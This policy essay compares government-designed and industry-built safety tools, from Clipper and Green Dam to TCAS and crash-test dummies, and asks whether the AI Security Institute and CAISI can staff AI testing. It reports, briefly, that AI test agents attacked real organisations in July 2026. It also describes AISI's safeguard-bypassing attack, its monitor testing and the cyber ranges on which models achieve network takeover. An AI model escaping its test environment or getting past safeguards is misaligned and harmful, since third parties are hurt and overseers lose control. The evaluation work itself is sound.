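NIST's face-recognition tests are voluntary, but they spread because airports, police forces and other buyers look at the results. A vendor that stays away may lose sales. Each vendor sends NIST a finished program, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendor hasn't seen, such as visa and police pictures. In 2019 NIST had enough entrants to compare how accurately 189 algorithms recognised people of different races, ages and sexes.

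How much commercial pressure a voluntary government test puts on developers depends on whether customers care about what it measures. A border agency suffers directly if its software confuses two travellers. A business choosing a chatbot has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, so a voluntary test for that danger would put less pressure on developers.

### One successful service and one failure from the same office

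The Government Digital Service built both Notify and Verify, so its ability to write software probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

Notify sends emails, text messages and letters on behalf of public bodies. A team that wants to tell people their application has arrived can open an account, write a template and start testing it without first negotiating a contract. The team can use Notify whether or not other departments join. Notify has sent billions of messages since it started in 2016, and Canada built its own version from the published code.

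Verify worked only if several organisations did their part. Someone claiming a benefit would choose a company such as Experian or the Post Office, which checked the person's details against passport records, credit histories and other data. The department then had to find the same person in its own records. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) reported that only 48% of people who tried to sign up succeeded at the first attempt, compared with a forecast of 90%. The 48% figure excludes people who gave up before finishing.

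Departments were slow to join as well. The Digital Service had expected 46 government services to use Verify by March 2018, but a year later only 19 did, and people could reach at least 11 of those through another online system. Most people claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, couldn't use Verify to apply, so officials had to do more of the work by hand.

Low use also kept the price high. The office had expected the companies to charge less per person as more people signed up, but the average price of a new verification stayed above £20. The office subsidised departments to keep them using the service, and most of them still didn't pay their bills. By September 2018, Verify and the programme before it had cost at least £154 million, or roughly £43 for each person who had signed up by February 2019.

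A government review in 2017 had called Verify "an innovative technical success". Verify met its specification, but too few people and departments wanted it. The government replied to the auditors that such difficulties are to be expected at the forefront of new technology, according to the BBC's *Verify*. That explains some early trouble, but not why the project continued through more than 20 reviews while its expected benefits for 2016 to 2020 fell from £873 million to £217 million. The National Audit Office couldn't reproduce the lower figure.

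Notify is the better model for an AI testing tool, because one evaluator can use a test harness productively even if no one else does. A scheme that needs every developer to share data in a common format would have the same problem as Verify.

### When another company owns the platform

The first NHS COVID-19 app failed because the government didn't control how iPhones let apps use Bluetooth. The app used this short-range radio signal to record which phones had been near each other. If a user reported symptoms, a central computer would work out whom to warn. Apple and Google had designed a system that did this matching on people's phones, and Apple restricted how apps that didn't use that system could use Bluetooth when they weren't open on the screen.

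The UK government began a trial of its contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. Officials later said the app had detected 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. Apple and Google's system detected 99% of both, though it was worse at judging distance. In June the government dropped its own design and switched to theirs.

The replacement, also an optional government app, came out in England and Wales in September 2020. Epidemiologists later estimated that about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly. The first app never launched nationally, so we can't fairly compare the two apps' popularity, but the estimate does show that many people will install an optional government app that works on their phones.

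A government-written filter for AI models would depend on developers even more than the app depended on Apple, because it would have to run inside their products. A harness depends on developers less, but its maintainers still have to keep up with developers' changes.

### Free filters for families

In August 2007 the Australian government began offering families free internet filters through a programme called NetAlert. Within days, a 16-year-old in Melbourne bypassed one of them in about half an hour. People had downloaded or ordered roughly 144,000 filters by early 2008, but the newly elected government estimated that only about 29,000 were still in use.

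Each family had to install the filter, adjust it and keep it running, and the children it was meant to protect often had a reason to get around it. Making the filter free solved neither problem. The new government closed the scheme and planned to require internet providers to filter websites instead, but later dropped most of that plan.

### The Home Office's detector for Islamic State videos

The closest precedent for a government-built AI safety feature is a machine-learning program that the UK Home Office announced in February 2018. It analysed the pictures and sound in videos to detect Islamic State propaganda. The London company ASI Data Science, now Faculty, built it with £600,000 of public money, according to ITPro's *Government unveils auto-blocking tool for extremist content*.

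The Home Office wanted small video sites to run the detector as people uploaded videos. Large platforms had their own software, but the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* argued that smaller companies often lacked the resources to develop any. Home Office analysts had found the group's supporters using more than 400 platforms in 2017.

In tests, the program reportedly detected 94% of Islamic State videos and wrongly flagged 0.005% of other videos. If a platform received 5 million uploads a day, including 100 Islamic State videos, the program would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 250 other videos. Only about 27% of its flags would be correct, but people would have only about 344 videos a day to check. A site with 10,000 uploads a day would get a false alarm about every two days.

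The detector's error rate is less certain than it looks. Faculty's *Home Office*, a promotional history, reports that YouTube engineers would consider such software workable only if it wrongly flagged no more than 0.005% of videos. To check this, Faculty ran the detector on a random sample of several hundred thousand videos. In a sample of 200,000, that rate would mean only ten mistakes, so the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high.

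The 94% also depends on what counted as propaganda. The company trained the model on more than 1,000 videos made by ISIS. In Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, one of the company's staff suggested that home-made videos by individual supporters might not be covered.

There is very little evidence that platforms used the detector. The Home Office gave Vimeo, Telegra.ph and pCloud as examples of companies that needed help, but Gizmodo reported that the department gave no release date. Faculty later wrote that the government had made the service free to many smaller platforms, but didn't name any that used it. In *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022), a case study for the trade association techUK, Faculty said that law enforcement had been the main user. A company promoting its work would normally name a well-known customer,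 so probably few platforms, if any, relied on the detector.

None of these accounts explains why. A small site would still have needed people to review the flagged videos and retrain the model as the propaganda changed. The makers also kept the details from the public so that terrorists couldn't learn to evade the detector, although the Home Office said it would share the method with smaller companies. The NSA could let anyone inspect and improve SELinux because its protection doesn't depend on hiding the code. Many filters for dangerous AI requests would be more like the detector, since publishing every detail would help people get around them.

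Faculty claims a different kind of success. According to its history, large technology companies had told ministers that automatic detection was impossible, and the working model proved them wrong. Matt Collins, who oversaw the Home Office team, recalled that arguments about policy became technical discussions once companies saw the evidence.

It is hard to give the detector much credit for what followed, because the Home Office acknowledged in its announcement that many large companies had already developed such technology and were reporting results. The demonstration may have made them move faster, but nobody has measured that effect. Still, £600,000 is a modest price for finding out whether a safety feature is feasible, even if no platform installs it. The Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, refused to rule out a law forcing companies to use the tool, and such a threat is more credible when the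 government has a working example.

### Direct File and the industry's Free File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened Direct File in 2024, a free website where people with fairly simple finances could prepare and submit their federal tax returns. It competed with commercial software and with Free File, a programme in which software companies offer free filing to people below an income limit.

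In a survey of about 15,000 users of the 2024 Direct File pilot, 69% rated it excellent and another 22% above average. The Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) points out that the survey reached only people who had just submitted a return. It missed roughly 230,000 people who had started a return but not submitted it, some of whom may have disliked the service or found that it didn't cover their circumstances.

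The Treasury's figures show how few of the eligible people used either service:

| | Direct File, 2024 | Direct File, 2025 | Free File, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible filers | 19 million | 32 million | 98 million |
| Returns | 140,803 | 296,531 | 2.7 million |
| Share of eligible filers | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Reported government cost per return | $226 | $138 | Very little |

TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), a report by the tax agency's watchdog, found that 59% of the 751,000 people who registered for the 2025 season never filed through the service. Some discovered they weren't eligible. Managers attributed the low numbers to a lack of outreach and to confusing media coverage, including reports in February 2025 that Direct File had already closed.

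The cost is less certain. The Treasury put it at $41 million or more for the 2025 season, while TIGTA counted $16.2 million for the fiscal year up to May. The figures cover different costs and periods, and both leave out some help from other parts of the agency. The agency had expected to spend $61.2 million that fiscal year, but fewer people used the service than it had planned for, and managers had orders to stop development in mid-March.

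Much of the cost of a service like Direct File doesn't depend on how many people use it. If the total had stayed at $41 million, about 2 million returns would have brought the cost down to $20 per return. Two million is 6% of the people eligible in 2025, more than twice the share that Free File reaches. Direct File was growing, but two seasons are too few to tell whether it would have reached 2 million returns.

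The Treasury announced the suspension of Direct File in October 2025, citing low use, high costs and the burden on the IRS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, "We have better alternatives", according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades*. Cost is the stronger reason for preferring Free File. Low use is a weak one, because 97% of eligible people still didn't use Free File after more than 20 years.

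Free File also shows the risk of a government relying on a voluntary promise from industry. In 2002 the IRS agreed not to build its own filing service, and tax software companies agreed to offer free returns. Congress's auditors at GAO thought the companies probably took part to help keep the government out of their market (*IRS Free File Program*, 2022).

The companies that offered free tax filing had little reason to make it popular. *Complexity and Insufficient Oversight of the Free File Program* (2020), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that 34.5 million people had qualified for free filing in 2019 but used the same companies' commercial products. Auditors phoned 200 of them, and 87 said they had paid. From this, TIGTA estimated that more than 14 million people might have paid for something they could have had free. Some companies had hidden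 their free pages from search engines.

The IRS banned that practice in a December 2019 deal. Elliott and Kiel reported in *IRS Reforms Free File Program, Drops Agreement Not to Compete With TurboTax* that the deal also ended the agency's promise not to compete. Two large companies that had prepared about 70% of the programme's returns later left it, and one cited the agency's demands for better service as a reason. GAO concluded that the IRS had little leverage over the companies that remained.

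Even a small government service gives companies a reason to keep their promises, because they know the state can serve their customers directly. Suspending Direct File weakened that incentive, and Nextgov's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) reported that a trade association for tax software companies welcomed the decision.

In May 2024 the IRS called Direct File permanent, and in January 2025 the incoming Treasury Secretary said it would stay open for that season. House Republicans tried to abolish it by law, but the National Taxpayers Union's *A better way forward on tax filing* explains that the clause broke the Senate's rules. The Treasury suspended the service anyway.

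The IRS published much of Direct File's code in 2025, but this hasn't kept the service going. Anyone who revived it would have to update it every year as tax law changed and get IRS approval to submit returns. Public code might be enough to keep SELinux going if the NSA stopped work on it, because Red Hat and Google would have their own reasons to maintain it.

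## Government-designed safety features and test devices that firms had to use

In the five cases below, a government chose a design and then pressed firms to use it by buying it, recommending it or writing it into law. SELinux and Direct File, by contrast, were optional. The Clipper chip, China's Green Dam filter and the EU's age-verification app all had serious problems. An aircraft collision-avoidance system and the dummies used in car crash tests did much better, and both have been compulsory for decades.

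### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that the NSA had designed to scramble phone calls. Officials wanted people to have strong encryption without losing the ability to wiretap them. Their solution was key escrow, in which the government keeps a way into every device. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains that each call began with a locked copy of its own key:

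1. The two phones agree on a fresh key for the call, and the chips use it to scramble the speech.
2. The chip sends an extra block of data, the law enforcement access field. It contains the call's key, locked with a permanent key unique to that chip, and the chip's serial number.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap read the serial number and take it to two government agencies, each of which holds half of the chip's permanent key.
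4. The two halves together unlock the call's key, and the police can then listen.

The receiving chip worked only if the access field passed a validity check, which relied partly on a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the data. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that this check was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes. Blaze's prototype could try roughly 26 blocks a second and would find one that passed in about 42 minutes on average. The user then had strong encryption with an access field that police could not use.

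The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw could make Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on the market. The flaw didn't let strangers listen in. Blaze had tested Tessera, a related card for protecting email and stored files. An AT&T spokesman, quoted in an article on the website of the digital rights group EFF, said Clipper phones gave users no access to the field. A 42-minute wait would also have put off most callers. NIST (1994) replied that the technology met its basic goal and pointed out that private firms could choose whether to use it.

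Firms could decline to use the government's Clipper encryption chip, but the government pressed them to adopt it. It bought Clipper phones for its own staff and made products with key escrow easier to export than other strong encryption. Industry executives feared that a federal standard would be the first step towards a legal requirement.

Few private customers bought the phones, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years. The flaw embarrassed the chip's designers, but a bigger obstacle was probably that buyers who wanted privacy had to accept a government-held key and a cipher that the public could not inspect. Foreign customers had even less reason to trust American agencies with their keys, and anyone could get free encryption software without escrow.

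### Green Dam

In 2009, China's industry ministry ordered PC makers to supply a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort with every computer sold in the country after July 1. Officials said the filter would protect children from pornography, but it also blocked political material.

The ministry had bought the filter from two companies. According to Li, Chan and colleagues, the image filter came from Jinhui, which specialised in detecting pornography, and the text filter came from Dazheng, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. PC makers could comply by putting a CD in the box, according to HotHardware's *China's Mandated Site-Blocking SW is Pirated*, so the order didn't oblige families to install the filter. But OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* reports that the ministry was working with other departments to require the software in primary and middle schools by the end of May.

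In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) of the University of Michigan described serious security holes that they had found in less than a day. Any website a user visited could take control of the computer, so installing the filter made a child's PC more vulnerable to hackers. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for each web address it checked. A malicious site could supply a longer address, which spilled into neighbouring memory and let the site run its own commands.

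Green Dam also wasn't a very good filter. Global Voices (2009) reported that Chinese volunteers found it had no effect in Firefox. The American company Solid Oak said that Green Dam contained code from its filter, CyberSitter, and fetched updates from Solid Oak's servers.

Just before the deadline, the ministry postponed the order, though some manufacturers had already begun shipping the software. In August it said that only schools, internet cafés and other public places would have to use the filter. Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* attributes the delay to bugs and widespread protests, and openDemocracy (2009) lists the episode among ten that year in which public scepticism online forced officials to back down. The US government had also objected on trade grounds, so it is hard to know how much the security findings mattered.

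Requiring Green Dam made its security holes far more dangerous than they would have been in an optional filter, which would have endangered only its own customers. The order would have put the same holes in tens of millions of new computers a year, and an attacker could have used one method to reach every machine that ran the software.

### The EU's age-verification app

The European age-check app is a current example, and its designers took privacy much more seriously. A user proves their age once to an issuer approved by a member state, such as a bank or a post office. The issuer then sends signed proofs of age to the user's phone. When a website requests proof of age, the app presents one, and the site checks the signature against a list of trusted issuers. *Clear Human Web* (2026) notes that the website doesn't have to register with anyone to do this.

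A plain proof works only once, because showing a site the same proof twice would reveal that the same person had come back. The preferred method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid proof without revealing that proof. The phone can reuse the underlying proof until it expires.

#### Legal status

Nobody has to use the EU's age verification app yet. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms open to children to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the Commission offers the app as one way to help meet this duty. In April 2026, the Commission recommended that member states make age verification available by December 31. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* (2026) reports that countries face no fine for missing the date. The Commission wants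 countries to start from its code so that their national apps work together, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission advocates consistent European approach to age verification*.

The Commission's proposed Kids Act, published in September 2026, would put much more pressure on firms. Children could open their own social media accounts only from the age of 15, or from 13 with a parent's help. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the proposal also covers games, app stores and AI chatbots. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports that enforcement would rely on the Commission's app and that fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide sales.

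The proposal is still some way from becoming law. On December 4, 2026, the European Parliament and the member states were still working out their positions (Meineck 2026, *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen*). The draft accepts age estimation as well as verification, so a platform could probably comply without the app. Most governments support a minimum age, but Estonia opposes one, and its culture minister argued that children would find ways around it (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*). The EU's data protection supervisor considers the planned age checks unnecessary and immature (Meineck 2026, *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*).

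#### Security and uptake

Within hours of the app's launch in April 2026, the security consultant Paul Moore showed that someone with access to a user's phone could get past the app's PIN and other protections. TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem* reports that the app also left photos and biometric data unencrypted. The Commission said that Moore had tested an outdated demonstration version, which he denied, and that it had fixed the problem two days after the launch. The app's code was public, unlike Clipper's secret cipher, so outsiders could check it and found these faults before most Europeans could install the app.

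Stopping children from using someone else's proof is much harder. In heise's *EU age verification app*, the cryptographer Olivier Blazy gives the example of a nephew who borrows an adult's phone and uses the app to pass the age check. In July, Moore got past a newer version in two ways, one of which was to forward the website's request to another phone that held a genuine proof. Better code won't fully solve this problem, because the app's privacy rules prevent the website from learning whose proof it has received.

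Moore told TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) that governments would respond to this failure by demanding people's identities. The Commission has a more modest aim for the app, to keep children from coming across unsuitable material by accident, and it also relies on parents. A tool that children can get around may still achieve that, but it is much weaker support for a law that bans under-15s from having their own accounts.

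The rollout has been slower than the Commission suggested. In April, Gkritsi and O'Regan (2026) reported in *Online age checks are coming in Europe* that it would begin within weeks. In September, seven of the 27 member states were pilot countries, and the Commission expected the app to be available across the EU by the end of the year. The app could be available without being widely used, since people have to install it and platforms have to accept it.

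Letting companies choose the tool can fail too. Australia banned social media for under-16s but let platforms decide how to check ages. In a trial described by Reuters, testers opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16, and the platforms did not ask for proof of age on any of them.

### How TCAS became compulsory

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a government-designed safety feature that airlines have to install, and it works. The FAA began the programme in 1981 and paid research organisations, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE, to develop the system.

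TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, height and closing speed, then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before the aircraft meet. Two airliners flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so when they are 8 nautical miles apart they have 30 seconds left. At cruising height, TCAS first warns the pilots of traffic and then, with about 35 seconds left, tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

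In 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring airliners with more than 30 seats to carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system. Engineers had already been developing the system for years, and an airline had tested prototypes on ordinary flights. Congress still had to move the deadline from 1991 to the end of 1993.

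Competing manufacturers, not the government, made and sold the units. They followed a common standard that specified in detail the logic for choosing a command. Committees that included manufacturers, airlines and pilots revised the standard as problems appeared. For example, early versions gave too many unnecessary alerts, and an update in 1993 reduced them.

The most serious failure came over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had just told the first crew to descend. That crew followed the controller, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller, and engineers improved how it reverses a command when one aircraft doesn't respond as expected.

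The system is also designed not to give climb or descend commands close to the ground, where they could cause a crash. When an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the airliner's crew had received a traffic warning but no command.

### Crash-test dummies

The US government specifies the dummies used in car crash tests but leaves most of the car's design to carmakers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes each dummy's drawings, materials and calibration tests. For example, when a laboratory drops the standard male dummy's head from 376 millimetres onto a steel plate, the head's peak acceleration must be between 225 and 275 times that of gravity. Different laboratories can then be fairly sure that their dummies respond to a crash in the same way.

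In a frontal test, the car hits a barrier with dummies in the front seats. Instruments record the forces on the head, neck, chest and legs, and the law sets a limit for each. The score for the head is:

HIC = (average acceleration in g)^2.5 × duration in seconds

Testers use whichever period of up to 15 milliseconds gives the highest score, and the limit is 700. An average acceleration of 60 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 418, so the car passes. Raising the average by a third, to 80 g, roughly doubles the score to about 859, and the car fails.

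A carmaker can lower the score with a differently shaped airbag, a belt that tightens sooner or a front end that crumples more gradually. US law has required airbags since the late 1990s, but officials don't tell carmakers how to design them. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA buys some from dealers and tests them.

General Motors designed the crash-test dummy that the regulator adopted as its standard adult male in 1986, although the company's own cars have to pass the tests. The regulator could accept a carmaker's design because it could examine the drawings, repeat the calibration tests and set the injury limits itself.

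#### Whose body the dummy represents

That dummy, the Hybrid III, represents a man about 5 feet 9 inches tall and roughly 172 pounds. American frontal crash rules used no adult female dummy until 2000, when NHTSA added one to its standard. Carmakers began phasing in the tests with 2004 models. The female dummy represents a very small woman, 4 feet 11 inches tall and about 108 pounds. It is largely a scaled-down version of the male, although a woman's pelvis and neck differ from a man's in shape as well as size.

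In 2019 researchers at the University of Virginia found that women wearing seat belts had 73% higher odds of serious injury in frontal crashes than men in comparable ones. The crash-test dummy may not be the main reason, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later attributed much of the difference to the cars women drive and the crashes they have. Women still had more leg injuries than men in similar crashes.

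In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented the design for a new crash-test dummy, the THOR-05F. It also represents a small woman, but engineers based its shape on women's bodies, and it has more than 150 sensors. The department said it would consider using the dummy in its safety ratings and compulsory tests after further rulemaking. Publishing a design is not enough by itself, because carmakers have much less reason to design for a dummy that isn't in the official tests.

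### Measuring devices and product features

These cases suggest that governments should specify the test device and let firms design the safety feature. A poor test device can push every firm towards the wrong target, as the male dummy may have done, but firms can still exceed the minimum. A flaw in a compulsory feature ends up in every product, and a firm that finds a better method may not be allowed to use it.

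TCAS doesn't fit this rule. It is a product feature, down to the logic that tells a pilot to climb. The EU app doesn't fit neatly either, because it measures something, the user's age, while forming part of the service. Two other differences between the cases explain more:

| Design | Does the person using it want it to work? | Do different firms need a common design? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | They want the encryption but not the government's key | Yes, the phones at both ends must match |
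| Green Dam | Some parents do, but many other users don't | No |
| EU app | Adults may, but children under the age limit often don't | Partly, since websites must accept proofs from every country |
| TCAS | Yes | Yes, or two aircraft might both climb |
| Crash-test dummy | Carmakers want a repeatable test | Yes, or nobody can compare results |

Pilots have good reason to want TCAS to work, because they are on the plane. They also can't get the full benefit from a private design that other aircraft don't share. Clipper needed a common design too, but it failed because its distinctive feature served the police against the customer's interests. TCAS also had years of trials before the law required it, whereas the Green Dam order gave manufacturers about six weeks. Aircraft also change slowly enough for a standard to keep up.

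Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they count against requiring developers to use a government-written filter for dangerous AI requests. The people the filter is meant to stop would try to get around it, and each developer's filter can work even if its rivals use different ones. A government would do better to specify how to measure a filter's failures and let developers design the filter.

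The argument for a common design is stronger when AI agents from different companies must interact. A stop signal, for instance, is of little use if each developer's agents recognise only their own version. A government could reasonably commission such a feature and make it compulsory after long trials, as Congress did with TCAS.

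## Whether governments can hire the experts and keep pace

The US car safety regulator could adopt a crash test dummy designed by General Motors because its own engineers could check the design. An AI regulator needs people with comparable expertise in AI, but most of them work for the developers it would be checking.

### Money, staff and pay

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more funding than its US counterpart, CAISI. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, now short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year from Congress, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. A temporary loan from a government technology fund raises CAISI's total to about $15 million for fiscal 2026.

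| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's headcount |
| Top pay | £145,000 | About $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale, more under special rules |
| Nationality | Some jobs are open to anyone | US citizens only |
| Hiring in 2026 | Inviting cyber specialists to apply | No openings in any of its six teams at the end of September |

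The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office relies on contractors for its tests.

The AI Security Institute had to work around the civil service pay scale. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job notice for its cyber team, lists base pay of £76,475 for the most senior role, plus a "technical allowance" of £68,525 that nearly doubles it.

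The result is only about $190,000, close to the top of the ordinary US scale. Yet AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay can't explain all the difference between the two institutes. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, which helps AISI recruit. Herbie Bradley, who helped set AISI up, told CEPA that it succeeded because it had early political support, freedom to operate and money as well as talent. The job notice also offers early access to unreleased models and freedom from "product pressure", which a developer can't easily match.

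Developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams, but they clearly pay more than the government does. The America First Policy Institute says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal pay stops at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even a typical AI specialist. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere. He wants experts to come for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

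Short stays in government would bring in people who know how the newest models work. Such stays suit writing a test better than maintaining one, because the author may have left by the time the test breaks. Inspect continued after its creator left AISI, but that engineer then founded an organisation that helps maintain it.

### Why building takes more people

A government that buys a test needs staff who can write the specification and tell whether the finished test works. If it builds the test itself, it also needs subject experts, programmers and people to keep the system running safely.

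IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it, or $26 million a year for a minimal version. The full version would spend $24.6 million on developing tests and standards and $13.7 million on running tests and tracking AI progress. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 per employee, including overheads, those amounts would fund roughly 70 and 39 people respectively.

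Running tests is skilled work too. IFP points out that testers must experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best, then read long records to check whether the model really solved the problem or the question was faulty.

Computing is a smaller expense, about $5.7 million of the $84 million based on IFP's percentages. But newer models need larger token budgets, and raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task can make a run up to 20 times as expensive. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it shares with other users.

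Security also takes up staff time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a security engineer who would spend at least the first year securing its platform and products. AISI tightened its test environments after its agents attacked real organisations in July 2026, and said in October that the work wasn't finished. A government that only reads developers' reports doesn't need any of these systems.

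Test builders also need to see models early. If they can only try a test on models already on sale, they may not learn that it is too easy until a more dangerous model has been released. AISI and CAISI get early access mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 CAISI added three of its five agreements and renegotiated the other two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover tests before and after release. More money would let CAISI hire more testers, but it wouldn't require developers to give them models to test.

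### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government body can do this work at the frontier. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, and CEPA reports that it published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of Anthropic judging the model too dangerous to release. In February 2026, AISI described an automated attack that could get past the safeguards of the best-defended models. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that by July it was also testing the monitors that developers use inside their own companies.

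AISI's cyber team builds "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps to take over a company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

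A newer version of Mythos then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The AI Security Institute also reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. A range that no model can complete today may therefore be too easy within a year. A range that every new model completes can still show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the next one is more dangerous. AISI will probably keep needing harder ranges, so IFP's staffing plan looks optimistic. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major changes, which would let CAISI move people from building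 tests to running them. That may hold for a test of fixed chemistry knowledge, but in cyber the 70 builders would probably have to keep building new ones.

Governments also have less time to respond to what they find. AISI compared downloadable models with the best closed models, which stay under their developers' control. In 2026 it found that the leading downloadable models roughly matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. If a test reveals a dangerous ability in a closed model, officials may have less than half a year before people can download a model with a similar ability and remove its safeguards.

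### The strain on American agencies

CAISI has a small budget, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its technical team is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI and AISI jointly evaluated the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for uplift studies.

But Transformer also found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. Some of CAISI's work may not be public, since the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June. The gap is still roughly what one would expect between institutes with such different budgets.

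CAISI has also lost staff and has no permanent director. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists teams for agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, and says that none of them is hiring.

President Trump's June order put several agencies in charge of classified cyber tests, and at least one of them is short of staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Brennan Center, which is critical of the administration, also thinks the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The NSA largely escaped the cuts. Under the order, developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of testing, which gives an understaffed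 agency little time to test it, discuss the results with the developer and check any fixes.

Congress has begun to respond with the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

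No full House vote has been reported since, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it. Even if the bill passes, it would only authorise spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate bill. The president has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, which is more than the bill would authorise and close to IFP's minimal version. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the government's stopgap funding runs out on December 11 and that the year's science budgets are still unsettled.

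A law would give CAISI more stability, which might make recruiting easier. It would help less with pay, and $20 million is still under a quarter of what IFP thinks the full job requires.

### How much expertise a mandate would save

Governments also need experts if they require firms to build the tools. If a developer submits a 200-page report concluding that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, someone in government has to judge whether the tests support that conclusion. The FAA couldn't make this kind of judgment about the 737 MAX's flight software.

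Requiring firms to build the tools takes less government expertise than building them, but how much less depends on how closely the regulator checks the firms' work. A few scientists and statisticians could read the reports from a handful of frontier developers and spot a test with too few participants or an unrealistically small token budget. They couldn't tell from the reports whether a developer had left out an unfavourable run. To find out, the regulator has to see the raw records or repeat some of the tests, which requires a harness, a secure sandbox, access to the model and people who know how to use them.

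IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the staff needed for this closer kind of checking. A regulator that both built and ran tests would need about 109 people. One that left all the building to others would keep the 39 who run tests and follow the field. If it also kept 15 people who could write tests, so that it could recognise a bad one and make its own when a developer's answer looked doubtful, it would need 54 people, about half as many. The 15 is a guess, and IFP's building figure includes some work on standards that a regulator would still have to do, so the saving may be smaller.

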